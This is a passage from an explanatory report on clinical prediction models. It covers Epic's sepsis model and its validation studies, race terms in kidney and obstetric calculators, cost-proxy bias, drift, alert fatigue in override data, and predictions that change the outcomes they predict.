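A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and these orders go into the electronic record. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem in 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before that point. With only scores from before the first such order, the AUC fell to 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48), slightly worse than chance.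 The positive predictive value was 5%, and 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave the doctor almost no information about whether a patient had sepsis.

Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. Earlier scores also rest on less data, with a median of 22 orders in the record at the first sign of treatment compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Leaked suspicion can't explain that drop of 0.09, so it might explain only about 0.06 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15. The method may also have lowered both models' AUCs, because it used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off. A patient who never had a relevant order could have days of scores, while one who developed sepsis might have only a few hours of them. These explanations don't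 make the model more useful to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

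The new version was better everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, positive predictive values were 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old. The new version's AUC hardly fell when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, so it seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one.

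The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, the same model would have caught fewer cases at Michigan. Michigan's 60% excludes the 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. With them included, the model caught about 42% of cases. No model could have given much warning for patients who were already so ill when they arrived.

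Other recent tests also found that the new version ranks patients better but that most of its alerts are still false. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also kept the scores hidden from clinicians, but ran a copy that nobody had retrained, at three Tufts hospitals near Boston.

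| Test | Version | Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 38,455 stays (IHPI) | 1 | Before clinicians intervened | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Michigan, 77,582 stays (Kamran and colleagues) | 1 | Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| The same stays | 1 | Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |
| Four health systems, 227,091 visits (Wong and colleagues) | 2, retrained | Before sepsis criteria | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
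| Mass General Brigham, 198,494 visits (Dutta and colleagues) | 2, retrained | Before sepsis criteria | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts, 31,951 visits (Tuttle and colleagues) | 2, not retrained | Highest score per visit | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The AUCs in the table are not directly comparable, because the newer studies included many people who went home from the emergency department. At Mass General Brigham, these patients made up 68% of visits. Hardly any had sepsis, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. The same effect probably explains some of the variation that Wong and colleagues found, since the AUC was highest in the two systems where the typical visit lasted about five hours. Wong and colleagues' comparison of the two versions on the same patients is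 the fairest evidence of improvement.

Measured accuracy also depends on which scores are counted. Most studies give each patient one score, the highest before sepsis or discharge, but clinicians see a new score every 15 minutes. At each hour of the stay, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This method gave an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.86 when each patient had one score. The positive predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues also judged each prediction over eight hours, but found an AUC of 0.84. The Tufts copy had no local training, and its test compared only patients at the same hour of their stay, which is harder than comparing patients across all stages.

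The result also depends on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 (the research definition the model was trained on), and 0.85 with the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

A warning that comes before a patient meets the definition of sepsis may still come after clinicians would have started treatment. At one threshold in the Mass General Brigham test, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said they would start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). Sepsis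 is easier to suspect in a written case than on a busy ward, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### One model in many hospitals

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health in New York pooled 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools. Several of the tools were less accurate in the pooled results than Epic had reported. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), compared with Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

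There is less evidence on sepsis than the total of 22 studies suggests. The studies cover seven tools, and only three studies concern the sepsis model, all of them its first version. Two of those three come from the same Michigan hospital, and the later one covers the entire period of the earlier one, so the analysis counts many patients twice.

The third study is more informative because it tested the same model at nine hospitals. It found AUCs from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. This may be because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

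Epic told TechTarget that the meta-analysis mostly covers first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients. It cited the 2026 validation in four health systems. This is a fair answer for the new version, but not for hospitals that still use the old one. A model can also stay accurate at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University, had an AUC between 0.906 and 0.960 at four community sites.

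Some studies suggest that Epic's first version helped patients despite its modest accuracy. The strongest is a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* is an interview with Epic's director of nursing informatics, who said that patients whose clinicians saw the sepsis warning got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. The hospital ended the trial early because of the results, and trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate benefits. The warning also came with a procedure for doctors and pharmacists, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of the score.

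A before-and-after study by Cull and others reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital once an alert was in use. Dutta and colleagues consider the study highly prone to bias because Cull's team identified patients from billing codes. Staff who are more alert to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no one's treatment improved.

A less accurate model can still speed up treatment. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes another sepsis model, used in a children's hospital system, that was less accurate than its vendor had reported. The study, also a before-and-after comparison, found that the average time to the first dose of antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes after the model was introduced, a borderline result, and that children got intravenous fluids about 17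 minutes sooner. Deaths did not change significantly.

### The same score with a different risk

To see how a wrong risk estimate harms patients, it helps to work out when treatment is worthwhile. Let p be the patient's risk of having a disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The expected benefit of treatment is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when

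p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

If treatment helps a patient with the disease nine times as much as it harms a patient without it, the treatment threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose a model predicts an 8% risk for each of 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, but 40 patients in group A and 120 in group B have the disease. In total, 160 of the 2,000 patients have it, which is 8%, so the model would appear perfectly calibrated in a check of the whole hospital.

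A doctor who follows the score treats nobody. This is right for group A, whose true risk is 4%, but wrong for group B, whose true risk is 12%. Treating everyone in group B would do 120 × 9 = 1,080 units of good and 880 × 1 = 880 units of harm, so group B loses a net benefit of 200 units. The doctor can't see the error, because the screen shows 8% for both groups.

Researchers usually compare the AUC between patient groups, but it might not reveal that the same score means a different risk in different groups. Wong and colleagues checked the revised sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no AUC that was out of line with the group's rate of sepsis. This is reassuring only about how well the model ranks patients within each group.

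In the Tufts results, the same threshold worked differently across age groups. At a score of 25, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. It raised a false alarm for fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. Flagged patients were also more likely to have sepsis if they were young (23%) than if they were old (14%), which suggests that a lower threshold might suit young patients. However, only 54 young patients had sepsis, so the figures for that group are imprecise. Sensitivity varied less by race, from 57% to 63%.

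The treatment threshold also requires an actual probability, and neither the Epic sepsis score nor Epic's ward score is one. In the data Dutta and colleagues analysed, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at high scores that few patients reached. A hospital has to work out from its own records what risk each score corresponds to.

### Race as an input

Developers have sometimes added race to a formula to prevent this kind of error. If Black patients in the original data had worse outcomes than other patients with the same test results, a term for race makes the predictions fit both groups. The objection is that race usually stands in for something else, such as poverty, poor access to care or a condition the developers didn't record. A term for race then assigns the average effect of those causes to every Black patient, including patients they never affected. The term can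 also be out of date or wrong.

Until October 2024, the kidney donor index included a race term that multiplied the predicted failure rate of a Black donor's kidneys by e^0.179, or 1.20. In 2019, the kidneys of the 61-year-old donor described earlier had a value of 1.41, just below the high-KDPI cut-off of 1.46. If the same donor had been Black, the value would have been 1.69 and the kidneys would have been labelled high-risk.

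The transplant network removed race and hepatitis C from the formula partly to make its predictions more accurate, according to OPTN's *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (2024). The other weights would have been unsuitable without those two terms, so analysts refitted the formula to first-time kidney transplants from 2018 to 2021, as Miller (2025) describes in *Updating the kidney donor risk index*. After six months, HRSA reported that the change was having the expected effects on the affected donors' scores. Better scores should lead to fewer unused kidneys, given what happens at the cut-off, but a change in scores doesn't show that surgeons accepted more kidneys.

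Race also affected who could join the waiting list. Laboratories use creatinine to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter, and a widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. American candidates can start building up waiting time when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before the multiplication got 20.9 after it, so had to wait until the disease got worse.

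In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended dropping race, according to *14,280 Black patients moved up transplant waitlist after race scrubbed from criteria* in Becker's Hospital Review. From January 2023, the transplant network had hospitals correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the older equations had delayed. By mid-March 2024, 14,280 had moved up the list and nearly 3,000 of them had received a kidney, Good Morning America reported. Some would have received one anyway, and because kidneys are scarce, other candidates must have waited longer. But this is a rare case of an institution correcting a score's past effects as well as its future ones.

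Removing race from the equation for estimating kidney function did not eliminate its errors. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker, Eneanya and colleagues compared equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The 2009 equation overestimated function in Black patients by a median of 3.7 units and was nearly right for others. The new creatinine equation underestimated it in Black patients by 3.6 units and overestimated it in everyone else by 3.9. The two errors are similar in size for Black patients, but an underestimate puts them on the transplant waiting list earlier, while an overestimate delays them.

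In 2007 Grobman and colleagues published a similar calculator for women who had given birth by caesarean and were considering a vaginal birth. It lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 25 who had never given birth vaginally and whose caesarean was for a reason unlikely to recur, the predicted chance was 75% if she was white and 60% if she was Black. A doctor who saw 60% might recommend another caesarean. In 2021 Grobman and colleagues replaced the calculator with one that leaves out race and ethnicity and includes treatment for high blood pressure. The new calculator has an AUC of about 0.75, similar to the old one, so race was not needed to rank women well. The new calculator's effect on how many women attempt a vaginal birth is less clear.

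### Cost as a substitute for need

A score can disadvantage a racial group without using race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted patients' costs, which are easy to get from insurance records.

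Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it appeared well calibrated. But at the cutoff score for automatically qualifying for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Like group B in the example above, they had greater need at the same score.

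Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting patients by illness would raise the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. A hospital that checked only how accurately the original algorithm predicted costs would have missed this disparity.

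### Drift

A model that is accurate when a hospital introduces it can become less accurate later, which researchers call drift. The patients may change, as they did during the pandemic. Doctors may adopt a better treatment, so that fewer patients die at a given level of illness. American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, and a model that relied on the old codes would have missed diagnoses recorded with the new ones. A software update that renames a laboratory test can also leave a model without one of its inputs. Using the model can itself change its accuracy.

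Drift can make calibration much worse while leaving the AUC almost unchanged. Suppose a new treatment halves every patient's odds of death. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% had odds of 0.25 and now has odds of 0.125, which is a risk of 11%. The ranking of patients stays the same, but the score still predicts 20% for this patient. If doctors offer a risky operation to anyone above 15%, they will offer it to this patient even though it is no longer worthwhile.

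Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict acute kidney injury from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals, and tested them on admissions up to 2012 (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated risk.

The pandemic caused a much faster change in the Epic sepsis model's alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after hospitals cancelled planned operations in early 2020. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of this increase was appropriate. Kamran and colleagues cite a finding that the model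 ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19. Still, a threshold that staff could cope with in February produced more than twice as many alerts per patient a few weeks later.

More recent monitoring at Mass General Brigham detected no drift. Dutta and colleagues calculated the revised model's AUC for each week from mid-March to the end of August 2024, along with a second measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. They covered less than six months in one health system, and the model itself did not change during that time. Neither measure directly tests calibration, which is what had drifted in the veterans' hospitals.

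## Ignored alerts and alert fatigue

Most of the alerts from Epic's sepsis models were false, so staff had good reason to ignore many of them. But people who are used to ignoring alerts may also ignore the few that matter. Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from medication alerts rather than alerts from prognostic scores. Medication alerts usually follow fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that doctors should not combine.

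### What the system records

Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Together the two can cause serious bleeding. The system finds the pair on its list of drug interactions and shows an interruptive alert. If the doctor cancels or changes the order, the system records the alert as accepted. If the doctor keeps the order, it records an override, often with a reason chosen from a menu. Doctors can also close some alerts without giving a reason or postpone them to the next visit.

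An alert from a prognostic score works the same way, except that the suggested action may be a test or an examination. Interruptive pop-ups are the most common form of alert in practice, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review.

A doctor's first recorded response to an alert can be misleading. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many doctors who had apparently accepted a medication alert later entered the same prescription again, so the study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

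### How often clinicians override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies, reports a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Another review, of 34 studies, found a range of 55% to 98%.

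Override rates can be lower when the count includes other kinds of medication alert. In one group of outpatient practices, about 2 million medication orders set off 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 82,889 of them (52.6%). At a large teaching hospital, the rate was 73.3% for alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs.

Alert response rates for predictive models are hard to compare because each hospital counts a different response. *Alert to Action* describes sepsis alerts at 14 hospitals run by Ochsner Health, where staff were recorded as acting on 8.7% of alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% in September. The September rate was still enough to put Ochsner in the top tenth of Epic's users. At another health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary.

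Clinicians responded more often to other score-driven alerts. In the suicide screening trial, clinicians decided to screen the patient at 121 of 289 visits with a pop-up (42%) and at 12 of 307 visits with only an icon (4%). *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that emergency nurses passed about 55% of a sepsis model's alerts on to doctors. Telling a colleague takes less effort than starting treatment, which may partly explain the higher figure.

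A machine learning system can also limit alerts to a small share of prescriptions. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, one such system flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Some of the accepted changes only added a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easy to agree to. A lower alert rate doesn't guarantee higher acceptance, since doctors accepted 43% of alerts from a similar product with an alert rate of 0.4%.

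### When overriding is right and when it is dangerous

If 12% of alerts are correct, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would override 88%. Pharmaceutical Press cites a study of an emergency department where 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90%, and in most cases this was the right response. A much lower override rate there would have meant many unnecessary changes to treatment.

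The same override rate can be dangerous if most of the alerts are valid. In the outpatient practices, prescribers overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function, which matter because some drugs build up in the body when the kidneys work badly. Reviewers checked the charts for 600 overrides of all types and judged 53% appropriate, including 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney overrides. At the teaching hospital, the corresponding figures for allergy and kidney overrides were 96.5% and 2.2%.

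*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, another study of kidney alerts, found somewhat better judgement among prescribers. They overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and reviewers considered 85 of a sample of 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Most of these 85 were for patients whose kidney function had dipped or fluctuated only briefly. The doctor may know about such a change, while the alert depends on the latest result.

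Even prescribers with high override rates are often right to override an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates, and 68.2% were appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms including sharp falls in blood pressure (45 overrides) and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction (34).

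A minority of inappropriate overrides can account for most of the harm. In a study of intensive care units, about four in five alert overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with an adverse drug event. On these figures, inappropriate overrides accounted for about 60% of the events. The count includes potential as well as definite events, so not all of these patients were injured.

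Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. Most of this research therefore shows whether a reviewer thought doctors should have heeded an alert, not whether patients did better when one appeared.

### A randomised trial of kidney-injury alerts

Acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases, so an alert might help. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

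The alert was triggered by a rise in creatinine, so it detected existing kidney injury rather than predicting it. When a clinician who could write orders opened the chart, a window displayed the diagnosis and a link to a set of low-risk tests, but no advice specific to the patient. If the clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the alert did not appear to that clinician again for 48 hours. For patients in the usual-care group, the system logged the alert but did not show it.

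The alerts changed care slightly. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, ordered urine tests for 17.0% and 14.9%, and recorded the kidney injury for 70.0% and 63.0%. They consulted kidney specialists at the same rate in both groups. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

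At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the usual-care group (8.6%). The relative risk was 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72). The two hospitals had only 765 patients, 13% of the total.

There are reasons to take this difference seriously. Chance alone would rarely produce one so large (p = 0.003). The death rate among patients with kidney injury at these hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so the usual-care group's rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the relative risk to 1.58, but the confidence interval still excluded 1 (1.08 to 2.31). Wilson and colleagues had also decided to compare hospitals before the alerts began at either of these two.

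But they decided to group the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and a few of those splits may show a striking difference by chance. Their planned comparison across all six hospitals gave a borderline result for deaths (p = 0.05). In the whole trial, 8.9% of patients died both with and without alerts, so if alerts look harmful at some hospitals, they must look helpful at the others. Deaths were 11% lower with alerts at the four teaching hospitals, although this difference was not significant (relative risk 0.89, 0.74 to 1.06).

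It is also unclear how the alerts could have caused the extra deaths. Dialysis and worsening kidney injury did not increase similarly, and Wilson and colleagues found that fluids, drugs, consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. Deaths rose by 7 percentage points, a larger increase than in any treatment they measured across the trial. Wilson and colleagues suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important work or lead them to do something unnecessary, but they call the finding "hypothesis generating". The finding is a good reason to test alerts before introducing them, but only weak evidence that these alerts caused deaths.

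A second trial might have answered the question. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) planned to include the two non-teaching hospitals in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, but the ethics board refused, even though interim data from the teaching hospitals showed no harm. The refusal spared patients a possible risk but left that risk unmeasured for hospitals that already use such alerts.

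The second trial included 5,060 patients at the four teaching hospitals. Its alert listed drugs the patient was taking that might affect the kidneys and linked to the page where a clinician could stop them. Death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury occurred in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (relative risk 0.92, 0.83 to 1.01).

Other research has not found a general increase in deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) with alerts. Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts (5% to 28%), but the review rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. Adding treatment advice to alerts does not reliably help either. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and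 colleagues, 2024) randomised 2,208 patients in China to usual care or to an alert combined with a package of recommended care. The alert and care package changed treatment but did not improve outcomes.

### Why the override rate does not measure influence

An accepted alert may match what the doctor was going to do anyway. In the second kidney trial, clinicians stopped at least one of the listed drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of patients without it, so the alert made a difference for about five patients in 100. A hospital that counted every patient in the alert group whose drug was stopped as an accepted alert would report an acceptance rate of 61%, although the alert made a difference in about one in twelve of those cases.

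Clinicians may also accept an alert without acting on it. In the suicide screening trial, they chose to screen at 121 visits, 42% of those with a pop-up, but documented a risk assessment at only 63 of the 121. Some may have asked the questions without recording the answers. Clinicians still documented an assessment at 22% of all visits with a pop-up, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. The alert therefore had an effect, but the 42% figure overstates it.

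Clinicians who override an alert may still respond to it usefully. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analyses an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. They said they would measure the blood pressure again in 283 of the overrides, review the chart in 188, and discuss the matter with the patient in 179, which together make up 88% of the total. Measuring again is sensible because a single high reading may be misleading. Some clinicians may have picked the quickest option on the menu, but a hospital that counted all 742 overrides as ignored alerts would probably be wrong about many of them.

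The override rate also depends on how many people see the alert. In the first kidney trial, a typical patient's alerts reached seven clinicians. If six of them close the alert and the seventh orders the right test, the override rate is 86%, even though the patient got the test.

### Defining and measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to many of them. A high override rate alone doesn't show such a decline, because the rate may have been high from the first day. Researchers rarely make this distinction. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides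 were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant, lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes such as seasonal workload. They point out that fatigue should affect all types of alert. If doctors wrongly override one type much more often than others, they may be underestimating the danger it warns about, and a clearer warning might help more than reducing alerts overall.

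Nobody has yet validated this measure, and it can hide fatigue when most alerts are false. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts need action. At first, clinicians act on 8 of those 10 and needlessly on 4 of the other 90. A year later, they act on 4 of the 10 and none of the 90. Missed warnings have risen from 2 to 6, but the rate of appropriate responses is 94% both times (8 + 86 at first, 4 + 90 later). To detect this kind of fatigue, a hospital would have to separately track responses to the alerts that needed action, and someone would have to review charts to identify those alerts.

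The usual evidence for fatigue is that people who see more alerts override a larger share of them. In the outpatient study of kidney alerts and medication, prescribers who set off no more than 20 alerts in three years overrode 70% on average, and the 40 who set off more overrode 90.5%. Fatigue could explain this, but overriding could also lead to more alerts, because a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps prescribing the drug will set off the same alert at the next prescription. These 40 prescribers may also have had more patients for whom the drug was worth the risk.

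The kidney-injury trials provide a more direct test of alert fatigue, which should have weakened the alerts' effect on patient outcomes. In the first trial, the effect did not change significantly over time, and in the second, it did not depend significantly on how many of these alerts a clinician had already seen. However, the effects were so small that a decline would have been hard to detect, and clinicians may have been tired of alerts in general before the trials began.

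Hospitals take the problem seriously despite this uncertainty. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the true ones. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that Duke University Hospital chose response team nurses to review alerts from its sepsis model because experience with an earlier system suggested that frontline staff were too tired of alerts to be sent more. This protects ward staff, but the nurses receive the false alarms instead and may also tire of them.

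### Ignoring alerts and trusting advice

Doctors who override four alerts in five can still be prone to automation bias. In the experiments described earlier, doctors often followed wrong advice from a computer. Both behaviours make sense if people trust a system according to how often it has been right. Doctors learn to dismiss alerts that are right one time in ten and to accept advice that is right nine times in ten. As a result, they dismiss the occasional correct alert and follow the occasional wrong advice.

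The timing of the advice probably matters too. A medication alert usually interrupts doctors after they have chosen a drug, so following it means undoing a decision. But most physicians in the first Pakistani trial chose to consult ChatGPT, presumably because they wanted help. None of these studies tested the same clinicians with both unwanted alerts and requested advice, so this explanation remains an inference.

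Clinicians may rely on alerts that annoy them. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners' views. The doctors complained that alerts were too frequent and disrupted consultations, but they also found it reassuring that the system might catch something they had missed. Some doubted themselves after ignoring an alert.

Staff can make errors of omission if they assume that a patient without an alert is safe. In the first Michigan test of Epic's original sepsis model, 5.4% of stays without an alert involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the absence of an alert meant only a slightly lower chance of sepsis.

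## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

If nobody acts on a risk score, a hospital can check its accuracy by waiting to see whether the predicted event happens. Once clinicians act on the score, this check can mislead, because the score leads to treatment that changes the outcome. The hospital then records the changed outcome as evidence of how good the prediction was, and developers may use those records to build the next version of the model.

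Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A model that predicts readmission may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, which makes the prediction self-defeating. The prediction is self-fulfilling if a model predicts death and the patient dies after doctors stop life-saving treatment, as the model may lead them to do. These effects come from the use of the model itself, unlike drift caused by outside changes.

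### Warnings that work

A hypothetical ward has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. A model correctly predicts that 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients will deteriorate under the usual care. The hospital then introduces an alert for the high-risk group, and the extra attention cuts deteriorations in that group from 40 to 15, and in the whole ward from 50 to 25.

On the new records, the model looks much worse. It predicted 50 events and 25 occurred, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5. The alert's positive predictive value fell from 40% to 15%. The AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch off an alert that prevents half of all deteriorations.

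Smaller benefits would look like ordinary miscalibration. If Kaiser Permanente's programme reduced deaths by 16%, a mortality model that was perfectly calibrated for those patients beforehand would have had a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.84 afterwards.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) suggest that a benefit of this kind could also explain results such as the low AUC of Epic's original sepsis model at Michigan. They offer no evidence that it did, and the different definitions of sepsis are a simpler explanation. But a low AUC after a model's introduction can mean either that the model predicts poorly or that it is helping clinicians prevent the outcomes it predicts, and the AUC alone can't show which.

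### A harmful model that looks better

Van Amsterdam and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite case, which they illustrate with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

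To illustrate the effect on the model's accuracy, suppose each group has 100 patients and the centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast tumours: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Overall survival | 55% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

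When a model divides patients into only two groups, its AUC is the average of two shares. Here they are the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of the dead who had fast ones:

AUC before = ½ × (70/110 + 60/90) = 0.65

AUC after = ½ × (70/90 + 80/110) = 0.75

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC improves because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would consider the new policy a success.

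A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours but only 20% of those patients survive. The usual response is to recalibrate the model. If the centre lowers the prediction to 20%, the model becomes perfectly calibrated, but 20% is even further below the 50% cut-off, so doctors go on withholding radiotherapy and the harm continues. Every later check will find 20% predicted and 20% observed. The centre no longer gives radiotherapy to anyone with a fast tumour, so its new records can't show that 40% would survive with it.

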